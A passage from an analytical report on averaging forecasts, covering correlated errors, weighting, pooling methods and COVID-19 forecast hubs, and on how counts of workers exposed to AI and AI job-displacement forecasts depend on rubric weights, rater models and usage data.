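|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Averaging ten forecasts whose errors have a pairwise correlation (r) of 0.6 reduces error about as much as averaging 1.6 independent forecasts. The typical error is 20% smaller than a single forecaster's, compared with 68% if the ten were independent. Adding another ninety hardly helps, because the effective number of independent forecasts cannot exceed 1/r, or about 1.7. Averaging two forecasts with a correlation of 0.2 reduces error at least as much as averaging any number with a correlation of 0.6.

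*Forecast combinations* notes that forecasters often use similar methods and overlapping data, which leads to strongly correlated errors. The same problem could affect groups of AI forecasters, such as the language models whose forecasts *Two Heads Are Better Than One* pools. Collecting a hundred forecasts from language models is easy, but if the models learned from much the same text and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average of the hundred will be only slightly more accurate than a single forecast.

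The formula is also optimistic, because it assumes that the forecasts are unbiased. If every forecaster expects firms to adopt AI as slowly as they adopted earlier software, and firms adopt it much faster, all the forecasts will be wrong in the same direction, and no average of them will correct the error.

### Simple averages and estimated weights

It seems natural to give better forecasters more weight. John Bates and Clive Granger showed how to do this in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), the paper that started the modern literature. For two unbiased forecasts with error variances v₁ and v₂ and a covariance of c between their errors, the weight on the first that minimises the error variance of the combination is

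w₁ = (v₂ − c)/(v₁ + v₂ − 2c)

With these weights, the combined forecast's error variance is never larger than that of the better individual forecast. In 1974, Granger and Paul Newbold extended the method to more than two forecasts.

Equally weighted averages of forecasts have been hard to beat. In a 1982 forecasting competition run by Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon, a simple average outperformed the individual methods across 1,001 data series. Clemen (1989) reviewed the early literature, found that simple averages often did better than more refined combinations, and listed the reason as an open question. James Stock and Mark Watson later named this the "forecast combination puzzle". It also appears in data relevant to AI and work. When Véronique Genre and colleagues (2013) tried many ways of combining forecasts of GDP growth and unemployment, few beat the simple average.

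Most explanations of the puzzle start from the fact that analysts have to estimate the weights from past errors, and often have few of them. Suppose two forecasters have uncorrelated errors with variances of 4 and 6. The best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give an error variance of 2.4. Equal weights give 2.5, so knowing the two variances exactly would reduce the error variance by only 4%.

Suppose the analyst has ten past errors from each forecaster and estimates the variances from them. If the errors are normally distributed, the estimated weight will typically miss 0.6 by about 0.15. The combination's error variance then averages about 2.6, worse than with equal weights. The analyst would need about 22 past errors from each forecaster to match equal weights, and more if the forecasters' relative skill changes over time.

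Other work supports this account. Graham Elliott found in 2011 that the possible gain from the best weights is often too small to make up for the error in estimating them. Gerda Claeskens and colleagues showed in 2016 that estimated weights can bias a combination even when every component is unbiased. But Ryan Zischke and colleagues argued in 2022 that, in large samples, the variability comes from estimating the component models and that estimating the weights adds none.

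Learned weights can beat equal weights when there is enough data. The M4 competition, a later contest organised by Makridakis, had 100,000 data series. An equal-weight average came third on the yearly series, and the median of four simple models came sixth for point forecasts. But the method that came second overall learned how to weight nine models from 42 features of each series, such as its trend. The top three methods all learned from the whole dataset instead of treating each series separately.

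### Probability forecasts

Probability forecasts allow a direct test of the linear and logarithmic pools, and the results are mixed. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The extremized geometric mean of odds had the lowest squared error, and the plain geometric mean of odds also beat the arithmetic mean and the median. The best extremizing factor fell between about 1.2 and 3.9. A pooled forecast of 70% becomes 73% with the lower factor and 97% with the higher one.

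Results from the forecasting site Metaculus support the same conclusion. The table gives the mean squared error of three pooling methods on 847 yes-or-no questions with known answers. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

| Method | All forecasts equal | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
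| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |

The ranking is the same under the logarithmic score. But favouring recent forecasts improved every method by more than switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of odds did. Old forecasts make the average less accurate because they leave out recent news, which is a reason to check the age of AI forecasts before debating which formula to combine them with.

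Some of the Metaculus findings did not last. The site's own formula, which took account of forecasters' track records, had the best score at first, at 0.110 on 722 of the questions. It later lost that lead. Extremizing had a similar history:

- With a factor of 2.5, extremizing slightly improved the squared error of the recency-weighted pool but worsened its logarithmic score.
- With a factor of 1.5, it came out ahead on a more recent set of questions.
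- When an analyst repeatedly chose the best factor for the last 100 questions and applied it to later ones, the results over about 200 questions were almost the same as for the plain geometric mean of odds or the median.

This is probably because the forecasters changed. By the site's measure, their forecasts were 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% underconfident afterwards. Extremizing corrects underconfidence, so a factor that suited the earlier forecasts would have been too strong for the later ones. This also weakens the case for using the geometric mean of odds as a general rule, because that method gives more extreme answers than the arithmetic mean and did well on crowds that had been too cautious.

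The linear pool did slightly better in a contest with bolder forecasters. *Information Markets vs. Opinion Pools* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2005) used an online contest in which 1,966 people gave probabilities for 210 American football games. With equal weights, the linear pool had a mean squared error of 0.217, compared with 0.225 for the logarithmic pool. The logarithmic pool had the lower absolute error, but that measure favors exaggerated probabilities. None of the differences in mean scores was statistically significant, and each pool picked the winner in 144 games.

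Many of the less accurate contestants gave probabilities of 0% or 100%. Chen and colleagues changed these to 1% and 99% to compute the logarithmic pool, but such forecasts still had a large effect on it. Adding people beyond about 500 increased the logarithmic pool's squared error. The linear pool's accuracy levelled off at about 200 people, and including contestants who had done worse than someone answering 50% every time didn't reduce it. The contest may have encouraged extreme forecasts, since only the top few players won prizes.

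Weighting contestants by their past scores made little difference to either pool. The treatment of missing forecasts mattered more. An earlier study of the same contest counted each missing forecast as 50% and found a prediction market significantly more accurate than the average contestant forecast. When Chen and colleagues left out the missing forecasts, the market's advantage was no longer significant.

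Discussion before pooling can help too. *Investigate discuss estimate aggregate structured expert judgement* describes a procedure in which participants research a question, make a forecast, discuss their reasoning with others and then make a second forecast in private. Analysts combine the second forecasts. On geopolitical questions, this did well against both an equally weighted linear pool and a prediction market. One benefit was that discussion cleared up differences in how people had understood the question, which a formula applied to the finished numbers can't do.

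### Full distributions and quantile averaging

Analysts who combine full distributions often use a third method, quantile averaging. A forecaster's 90% quantile is the value they think the outcome has a 90% chance of being at or below. The analyst averages the sources' 10% quantiles, then their 20% quantiles, and so on, and builds the combined distribution from these averages.

For normal distributions, quantile averaging means averaging the means and the standard deviations. In the earlier example, where source A expects 3% of workers to be displaced and source B expects 9%, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, it gives a normal distribution with a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 1 point, the same as the logarithmic pool. If B's standard deviation is 3 points, quantile averaging gives a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 2 points, whereas the logarithmic pool's mean falls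 to 3.6% because A is more confident. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (2026) notes that quantile averaging always has the same mean as the linear pool and never a larger variance.

Researchers disagree about whether it is better to combine the probabilities or the quantiles of forecast distributions. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) treats this as an empirical question for each application and proposes a family of methods that fall between the two.

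COVID-19 provided an unusually large test of combined forecasts. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many research teams and combined them, at first by taking the mean of the teams' quantiles and from July 2020 by taking the median. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models over 79 weeks on their forecasts of deaths one to four weeks ahead, including the combined forecast and a baseline centred on the latest weekly count. The score penalises wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them.

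The combined forecast had 39% less error than the baseline, only slightly better than the best single model, which had 37% less. But nobody knew in April 2020 which model would be best, and nine of the models did no better than the baseline. The combined forecast was also the only one to beat the baseline in every state and territory. Its 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time, while those of most individual models were much too narrow.

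The combined forecast performed worst when the trend changed. Like the individual models, it generally predicted too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling. During some waves, its 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. Accuracy also fell at longer horizons. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, the error at 20 weeks was about three to four times the error at one week.

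Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, tested whether the hub should weight teams by their recent performance. Weighting helped while they were developing their methods. They then stopped changing the methods and tested them on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. Weighting still improved forecasts of deaths, but it made forecasts of cases worse.

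They think the difference arises because a rise in cases gives early warning of a rise in deaths, and some teams consistently made good use of this. Cases have no equally clear early signal. In July 2021 a single model predicted the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best scores. The weighting formula was based on the previous 12 weeks, so it gave that model more weight. As the wave began to fade, the model predicted further growth, and within a few weeks it had the worst scores. Much the same happened with another model in the Omicron wave.

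A mean can fail badly when one team submits an extreme number. In February 2021, for example, Ohio reported a large backlog of deaths all at once, and forecasts for the state then differed by orders of magnitude. The median usually scored about the same as the mean, but it avoided most of these failures.

When there are no outcomes to check forecasts against, the choice of method has to depend on why the sources disagree. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, illustrated this with simulated epidemics. In one case, two models assumed that immunity fades and two assumed that it lasts, so their totals for the year were very different. Quantile averaging put a peak between the two likely results, where few outcomes fell. The linear pool kept both possibilities and scored better on 84% of the simulated outcomes.

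For the size of the epidemic's peak, fading immunity hardly mattered, and the models differed mainly in their assumed speed of spread. When the true speed was the average of the assumed speeds, quantile averaging did better on 71% of outcomes. The advice is therefore to use the linear pool when sources represent rival hypotheses and quantile averaging when their differences are more like random error. Many disagreements about AI are between rival hypotheses, such as whether AI will take over most research or remain a tool for ordinary office tasks.

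### How far the record carries over

The US Scenario Modeling Hub, another COVID-19 project, is the large test that most closely resembles long-range conditional forecasting. Its teams projected outcomes several months ahead under stated assumptions, such as high or low vaccination. The hub combined their projections with a linear pool that dropped the highest and lowest values. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the 14 rounds that the hub released between February 2021 and November 2022.

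A projection can be wrong because its assumptions didn't come true or because the model was bad, and the evaluation had to separate the two. In seven of the 14 rounds, a new variant made the assumptions obsolete, on average 22 weeks after the start. The evaluation therefore scored only the 31% of weeks and scenarios in which the assumptions had stayed reasonably close to reality.

On those, the combination had 46% less error on cases than a baseline that assumed no change, and it scored better than quantile medians. Its 95% intervals for cases contained the outcome only 79% of the time, but the median for individual models was 40%. It was less accurate on direction. It correctly predicted whether numbers would rise, fall or stay flat 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing, and it identified only 24% of the increases.

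Some projections were also accurate even though their assumptions were wrong. In 18 of 42 comparisons, the projections whose assumptions were closest to what happened were not the most accurate. A conditional forecast about AI could likewise be close to the truth despite wrong assumptions about AI progress, and its accuracy would then be weak evidence for the model behind it.

| Evidence | Same question for all? | Time to outcome | Outcomes scored |
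|---|---|---|---|
| Football games | Yes | Hours | 210 games |
| COVID-19 deaths | Yes | 1 to 4 weeks | 79 weeks in up to 55 places |
| COVID-19 scenarios | Yes, within each scenario | Up to a year | Parts of 14 rounds |
| Long-range AI impact forecasts | Rarely | Years to decades | Few or none |

In each of the first three rows, forecasters predicted the same quantity over the same horizon, and analysts could check many of their forecasts against what happened. Forecasts of AI's long-range effects seldom meet these conditions. If two forecasts are about different quantities, even the algebraic guarantee about averages fails, because there is no single true value against which to measure both errors.

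The reasons to distrust fine-tuned weights also apply to AI forecasts, and more strongly. In the two-forecaster example, estimated weights needed about 22 past errors per forecaster to match equal weights. Collecting that many would take about 220 years if each forecast covered ten years and the periods didn't overlap. Scoring forecasts for many occupations or countries at once would be faster, but one surprise in AI progress could make them all wrong together, so they would provide far fewer than 22 independent tests.

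Short-range questions are another way to build a track record. Forecasters who predict job displacement by 2035 could also predict next year's unemployment rate in occupations exposed to AI. Their results could show who makes careless errors or gives ranges that are far too narrow. The results would be weaker evidence about who is right for 2035, because some COVID-19 models went from best to worst within weeks.

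Weighting forecasts equally can give too much weight to exposure scores that several of them share. An analyst can correct for this by grouping the forecasts that use the same scores, without estimating each forecaster's accuracy.

The case for medians and trimming applies only partly to AI forecasts. Both methods protect against typing errors and broken models, which can affect any collection of forecasts. But the only model that foresaw the Delta wave was also an outlier, and a median would have given it little influence. For AI, it is worth finding out why a forecast is extreme before giving it less weight.

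The expected gains in accuracy do not carry over to long-range AI forecasts. The 39% reduction in error came from forecasts of weekly deaths up to four weeks ahead, and there is no reason to expect a similar figure for displacement by 2035. The 90% coverage of the intervals, the best extremizing factors and the small advantage of one pooling rule over another don't carry over either, because they depended on the habits of particular forecasters. If long-range AI forecasters share assumptions about how fast firms will adopt the technology, r could be high and the gain from averaging small. Estimating r would require data on past errors, which mostly don't exist yet. Close agreement among the forecasts can't replace that estimate, because it could come from good evidence or from a shared mistake.

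## Counts of workers exposed to AI

Many counts of workers exposed to AI are based on the same US task database and much the same question about each task, but they are harder to combine than these similarities suggest. One set of task ratings can yield 5.5 million exposed Americans or 74.1 million, depending on a single weight that the analyst has to choose.

### From tasks to workers

Most US indices start from O\*NET, a Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. The current version has 923 occupations and 18,796 pairs of an occupation and a task. A rater, who may be a person or a language model, reads each task and judges whether AI could at least halve the time it takes at equal quality. Quality is equal if whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped. In the rubric that Eloundou and colleagues introduced, the rater picks one of four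 classes:

- E0: AI would save little time, or quality would fall.
- E1: a general chatbot could halve the time on its own.
- E2: the chatbot couldn't do so alone, but extra software built on it could.
- E3: halving the time would also take the ability to handle images. Most analyses merge this class with E2.

Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% cut-off "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it because they expected real time savings to fall short of the ratings, and because raters found it easy to apply.

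The analyst then assigns a score of 0 to each E0 task, 1 to each E1 task, and δ, a weight between 0 and 1, to each E2 or E3 task. An occupation's score is the weighted average of its task scores. Eloundou and colleagues give core tasks twice the weight of supplementary ones, while some later indices weight tasks by the time they take. To count exposed workers, the analyst adds up employment in occupations that score above a threshold, usually 0.5.

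Take an occupation where E1 tasks fill 30% of working time, E2 tasks 50% and E0 tasks 20%. Its score is

0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × δ + 0.2 × 0 = 0.3 + 0.5δ

When δ is 0.5, the score is 0.55 and everyone in the occupation counts as exposed, but nobody does when δ is below 0.4. If the occupation employs a million people, raising δ from 0.39 to 0.41 adds a million exposed workers with no change in what AI can do.

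This method also gives everyone in an occupation the same score. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) avoids that by rating the tasks in a British survey and scoring each worker on the tasks they report, much as Arntz and colleagues did for the older automation scores.

### The weight on unbuilt software

Eloundou and colleagues set δ at 0.5 to reflect the extra investment that E2 tasks need. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) tests how much the results depend on that choice. It takes the ratings GPT-4 produced for Eloundou and colleagues in 2023 as a benchmark and compares them with new ratings from seven openly available models, using a rubric updated for 2026. The new rubric assumes an AI agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office software but cannot access a company's internal systems beyond the worker's own.

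Each model also received recent news and research passages about the task, and survey data on working conditions in the occupation. It had to split the task into parts and base its label on the part that takes up most of the time. Mouchel and colleagues built two indices from these labels. One weights the seven models equally, and the other, the calibrated index, weights them to fit observed use of Anthropic's model Claude.

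The table shows US workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Weight δ | Benchmark (GPT-4, 2023) | Seven models, equal weights | Seven models, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 1 multiplies the benchmark count by more than 13 and the calibrated count by about five. The calibrated index gives more exposed workers than the benchmark at weights of 0 and 0.25, and fewer from 0.5 upwards. The equally weighted index's count falls below the benchmark's between 0.5 and 0.75. Someone could therefore use the same data to report that newer ratings raise or lower the number of exposed workers, depending on the weight.

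The reversal happens because the raters used the classes differently. GPT-4 put 13.5% of tasks in E1 and 41.4% in E2 or E3. Six of the seven newer models put more tasks in E1 but only 12% to 24% in E2 or E3, so their counts depend less on δ. Some of this difference may reflect progress in AI, since an agent that can use office software needs fewer add-ons than a 2023 chatbot. The comparison can't show how much, because the rubric, the models and the instructions all changed together.

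The weight δ is part of the definition of exposure, so more data would not settle its value. Setting δ to 0 counts workers whose jobs AI could mostly speed up as it stands, which gives 5.5 million on the benchmark's ratings. Setting δ to 1 counts workers whose jobs AI could mostly speed up if developers had built all the extra software, which gives 74.1 million. Both are clear target quantities. The standard index sets δ to 0.5, so its score is exactly the average of the other two scores. It therefore already averages across two definitions, and its count of 36.2 million workers measures neither target quantity.

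The 0.5 could be read as the chance that developers will build the software only if these indices gave a date by which this would happen, which they don't. The chance would also differ from task to task, since software that reads a firm's invoices will probably be built before software that runs a courtroom. Data on software releases could inform such a forecast.

Choosing the weight that best matches where people use AI now does almost nothing to settle how many workers should be above the line. Among the five weights in the table, the benchmark's correlation with Claude use across occupations is highest at 0.5, and the calibrated index's is highest at 0.25, but both peaks are very flat. Between weights of 0.25 and 0.5, the benchmark's correlation rises only from 0.630 to 0.640, while its count more than triples. Usage data do provide some evidence about which occupations rank high.

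Even with δ fixed at 0.5, the count depends on other choices. It was 69.0 million instead of 39.0 million when the seven equally weighted models rated tasks without the passages, survey data and instructions about time. Scores for individual occupations can also change substantially. From the benchmark to the calibrated index, the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

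### Changing only the rater

In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had different AI models rate the same tasks using the same rubric. The 3.6-fold difference in average exposure mentioned earlier comes from this test. Agreement between models fell as low as 57%. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, which describes the results for GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, average exposure ranged from 14% to 51% of a job's tasks, and the share of occupations at high risk ranged from 3% to 51%. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them much lower.

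Even descriptions of these results can mix up units. Yin's own article, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), gives 14% to 51% as the share of occupations with high direct exposure, but the working paper's 3.6-fold gap in average exposure fits Northwestern's reading.

Percentage agreement can also make raters look more consistent than they are. In the original 2023 data, human raters and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was E1 in 81% of cases. But the humans chose E1 for about 15% of tasks and GPT-4 for about 14%, so two raters picking at random at those rates would have agreed about 75% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of labels was only 0.22. It rose to 0.65 when E2 tasks counted in full, so the raters differed most over whether a task needed extra software.

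The choice of rater also changes estimates of AI's effect on employment. Yin and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time in more and less exposed groups. For individual workers, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold depending on the rater. For counties, one rater's scores gave a statistically significant fall in employment, while another's gave a rise that was not significant. Yin's article describes this as a reversal from predicted losses to predicted gains, which slightly overstates the difference, since an insignificant rise is also compatible with no effect.

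Some of the disagreement is probably about what exposure means. Lund and colleagues report that Yin and colleagues' raters differed most on supervisory jobs and on jobs that mix mental and physical work, while ratings were stable for purely physical and purely linguistic work. A supervisor's tasks involve a lot of judgement and personal contact, and it isn't obvious what it would mean to halve the time they take. Yin and colleagues add that the method is circular, because it uses the technology to measure its own reach. They warn that re-running the old rubric with a newer model doesn't give a clean update, because the change in ratings combines changes in AI with changes in the rater.

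### Measures based on use

Researchers can use records of what people do with AI instead of asking people to imagine what it could do. Anthropic, for example, matches Claude conversations to O\*NET tasks. The results give the rubric some support. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) found that 68% of Claude use fell on tasks rated fully exposed in Eloundou and colleagues' data, and 3% on tasks rated unexposed.

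But Anthropic's usage-based score depends partly on those ratings, so using it to test them is partly circular. Mouchel and colleagues point out that a task gets a positive score only if it passes a minimum level of use and the 2023 benchmark rated it at 0.5 or more. An E0 task therefore scores zero however often people use Claude for it.

Usage records also depend on which occupations a platform attracts. *Who Uses AI?*, by Yin and Burhan Ogut, reports that computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of enterprise ones, but only 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs and accounted for 0.7% of conversations.

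Yin and Ogut estimated the effect of exposure on employment after 2022 several times, changing only the source of the conversation data. A one standard deviation increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points using the earliest consumer data from Claude, and 0.22 points using the latest. Switching from consumer to enterprise data reversed the sign of the estimate in every release that had both.

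They then corrected for the mix of customers by dividing each occupation's score by the ratio of its share of conversations to its share of employment. The estimated effect shrank by 93% with Anthropic's data, becoming indistinguishable from zero, and by 42% with data from Microsoft Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce as a whole. The correction can't account for differences within an occupation. Accountants who use Claude may do different tasks from those who don't, and no representative data exist to check this.

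Some usage measures define an occupation's exposure relative to other occupations. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert Drowns, 2025) defines it as the occupation's share of all Claude queries. Since these shares must sum to 100%, one occupation's exposure can fall simply because another's use grows. By contrast, in an index that measures the share of each occupation's tasks exposed to AI, every occupation can become more exposed at once.

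### Correlations between indices

Many of the indices rank occupations in different orders, which suggests that they are not all noisy measures of the same quantity. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) compared scores from about a decade of studies. On average, one score explained only 11% of the variation in another, and some pairs were negatively correlated. The most closely related pair, in which one score explained 49% of the variation in the other, came from the same study.

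Low agreement isn't surprising in that collection, because it includes measures of routine work, computer use, software patents and language models. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) notes that earlier indices found high exposure among lower-paid workers in repetitive jobs, while recent ones find it in cognitive, analytical and managerial work. Recent indices agree better with each other, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find that they converge on high-wage jobs as exposed. Even so, *Your Job at Risk?* (2026), a Princeton thesis that compared eight recent indices, found that some had little or no correlation with any of the others, and that two underlying factors fitted the eight indices' scores better than one.

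*Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (Espinal Maya, 2026) suggests what two such dimensions might be. It analyzed 11 indices across 207 occupations using principal components, a method that looks for the few underlying dimensions that explain most of the variation. The first component, AI's general relevance to mental work, explained 62% of the variation. The second explained 15% and separated augmentation, where AI helps a worker, from substitution, where it could replace one. Chanoi and Bangert Drowns found a similar split in wages, with assisting uses of Claude associated with higher pay and automating uses with lower pay.

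The substitution label needs some caution because one of the indices at that end of the second component, Eloundou and colleagues' E1 score, measures whether a chatbot alone could halve a task's time, not whether it would replace anyone. The component might partly separate tasks that AI can speed up now from tasks that need more software. The percentages also depend on which indices go into the analysis, and several of the 11 came from the same sources. Still, two occupations with the same overall exposure can clearly face different prospects, which a single score does not show.

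### Whether averaging helps

Averaging scores makes sense when several raters apply the same definition and make independent errors. It is especially useful for counts, because random errors don't cancel when an analyst applies a threshold. Suppose there are 100 occupations of equal size, 80 with a true score of 0.4 and 20 with a true score of 0.6, and each rater's random errors put a fifth of each group on the wrong side of a 0.5 threshold. Then 16 occupations wrongly move above the threshold and 4 move below it, so each rater counts 32 occupations above it instead of 20. Averaging the raters' scores before applying the threshold reduces these mistakes, but averaging their counts does not, because each count is too high for the same reason.

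Some evidence suggests that panels of raters do better. Among tasks that the benchmark rated 0.5 or higher, Mouchel and colleagues measured how often a task with observed Claude use scored above a task without it. This happened 54% of the time with GPT-4's ratings, close to guessing, and 64% to 67% of the time with the versions of the seven-model index. A finer scale explains part of the gain, but the panel still reached 60% to 64% when the researchers rounded its scores to GPT-4's three steps. Newer models and a newer rubric may explain some of the rest.

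A larger panel helps less if its members share errors. In Espinal Maya's tests, two Claude models' ratings of how much AI could help with a task correlated at 0.77 with each other, but at only 0.41 and 0.31 with an OpenAI model's ratings. The two Claude models may agree because they had similar training. Espinal Maya recommends using models from one family to correct for measurement error, but that correction assumes the models' errors are independent, which is least likely within a family. Three of Mouchel and colleagues' seven raters also share a common base, so the panel provides less information than seven independent raters would.

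Averaging also can't find the right overall level. If one model's estimate is that AI could speed up 14% of the average job's tasks and another's is 51%, the mean is 32.5%, and adding a third model will move the mean towards that model's estimate. Equitable Growth points out that researchers can't yet check exposure scores against evidence to see which are correct, so there is little basis for weighting the raters.

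Mouchel and colleagues' calibration shows what can go wrong when analysts learn weights from a substitute for the truth. Only 7.6% of the tasks had any recorded Claude use under Anthropic's measure, so the model with the lowest ratings fit best. It got about half the total weight, and two other models got none. Calibration lowered average exposure for the lowest-paid fifth of workers from 0.127 with equal weights to 0.086. Some of that drop may only reflect that these workers seldom use Claude. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the equally weighted version for describing what AI can do.

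Averaging across definitions causes a different problem. Suppose an older index scores warehouse packers 0.9 for exposure to automation by machines and a newer one scores them 0.1 for exposure to language models, while paralegals score 0.1 and 0.9. Both occupations average 0.5, although they face different technologies. The average doesn't measure what share of the work AI could do or indicate which kind of AI could do it, so no later observation could show it to be wrong.

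Composite indices often standardise each score to handle the difference in units. *Artificial Intelligence & Labor* (2026) uses a dataset from the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, with six standardised measures and a composite built from principal components. Standardising expresses each occupation's score as a distance from the average occupation. The average is then zero whether AI could speed up a tenth of all work or nine tenths of it, so the composite can be used to rank occupations but not to count exposed workers.

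*Your Job at Risk?* makes a more careful case for a composite, one that estimates what the indices have in common and so removes some of the error peculiar to each. The paper found Eloundou and colleagues' standard index, with δ at 0.5, to be the most reliable measure of that common part. This is useful for ranking, but reliability here means agreement with what the indices share, including any shared mistakes. The results are also hard to interpret as evidence of AI's effects, because higher composite exposure was associated with both larger total employment and a higher risk of unemployment.

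Frank and colleagues provide the best evidence for combining indices that measure different things. For each state, month and broad occupation from 2010 to 2020, they calculated the share of workers receiving unemployment benefits. Single exposure scores predicted this share poorly, but adding a combination of scores to a model that already included education, skills, region and season explained another 18 percentage points of the variation. The combination has a clear meaning because it predicts a specific outcome, unemployment risk, and can be checked against it.

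The combination may predict unemployment without measuring AI's effect. One of its component scores, according to Lund and colleagues, was exposure to large language models, which hardly anyone used at work before 2020. If that score helps predict unemployment in 2012, it must reflect other features of the occupations. Frank and colleagues themselves note that none of the exposure studies gives causal evidence about technology and jobs. A model that predicts who claims benefits also does not produce a better count of exposed workers, because that count is a different quantity.

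Analysts can also keep the indices separate and repeat the analysis with each. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the US think tank Economic Innovation Group, did this with five measures from four papers and found similar results. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) related exposure to a score for working conditions in 754 occupations and found a coefficient of −0.35 with a language-model index and −0.53 with an older AI index. Both were negative, but the second was about 50% larger in magnitude. Yin and Ogut's consumer and enterprise data gave effects in opposite directions. Averaging the two could have produced a result near zero, which a reader would have taken as evidence that AI had no effect on employment.

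## Forecasts of displaced and transitioning workers

Several organisations have tried to forecast how many people will lose their jobs, which exposure counts don't measure. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of US workers. The World Economic Forum reports that employers expect 128 million displaced jobs worldwide. McKinsey estimates that 11 million Americans may need to change occupation, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned of 10 to 20% unemployment. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from counting different things, but the Goldman Sachs and Amodei forecasts would still differ after being converted to the same scale.

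### Goldman Sachs's figures since 2023

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Effect on US unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 300 million full-time-equivalent jobs | Work exposed to AI, worldwide | Does not apply |
| August 2025 | 6 to 7%, range 3 to 14% | US workers displaced if firms widely adopt AI | Half a point |
| January and March 2026 | 6 to 7% | The same, with adoption taking about ten years | 0.6 points |
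| June 2026 | About 9%, or 15 million | US workers displaced over ten years | Less than 1 point in any year |
| October 2026 | Up to 9%, plus 3% from slower hiring | US workers displaced, and employment lost to weaker hiring | Larger if the economy slows |

The 300 million figure measures exposure by adding up parts of jobs, so two people with half their work exposed count as one job. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) repeats the figure and estimates that AI could automate tasks that take up 25% of US work hours, but Goldman expects AI to displace only 6 to 7% of workers. The later, smaller US figures are therefore not a downward revision of the 300 million.

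The first displacement forecast in the table, from Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025), assumes that AI will raise the level of labor productivity by 15% once firms have fully adopted it. The forecast's range of 3 to 14% shows how the result varies under different assumptions and has no stated probability. Goldman's economists also estimated that 2.5% of US employment would be at risk if firms across the economy adopted the uses of AI that existed at the time.

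Goldman kept the 15% assumption when its estimate rose to 9%, so the increase doesn't reflect a new view of how productive AI will be. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) reports that Goldman switched from measuring the stock of unemployed workers to measuring the flow of workers out of jobs. The flow can be much larger than the stock. If 1,000 people lose their jobs every month and each finds another after three months, 12,000 people lose jobs in a year but only 3,000 are unemployed at any one time. The stock also excludes people who stop looking for work.

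A detailed Chinese account of the October note, by 赵, in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*, gives the multipliers behind the new figures. In past data, each 1% rise in productivity from technology added 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points to cumulative job losses and took about 0.2 points off hiring. For a 15% gain, that gives

job losses: 15 × 0.5 to 15 × 0.6 = 7.5% to 9%

hiring: 15 × 0.2 = 3%

The 9% is therefore the top of the range these multipliers imply. Joseph Briggs, the Goldman economist responsible for the series, said "around nine percent" in June and "up to 9%" in October. Recording only the number would hide the change from a central estimate to an upper limit.

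*AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that Briggs first spoke of workers who would be "reallocated to new positions" and that the October note calls them displaced. But in the transcript of the June conversation that Goldman published, Briggs uses both words in consecutive answers about the same 9%. Goldman expects most of these workers to lose their jobs ("displaced") and then find new ones ("reallocated").

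Adding the 9% and the 3% to get 12% of workers displaced would be a mistake, because someone a firm never hired has not lost a job. The 9% may also include some people who left by choice, because separations in Goldman's occupation-level data include quits. Neither figure is net of the new jobs that Goldman expects AI to create.

### Jobs, occupations and an unemployment rate

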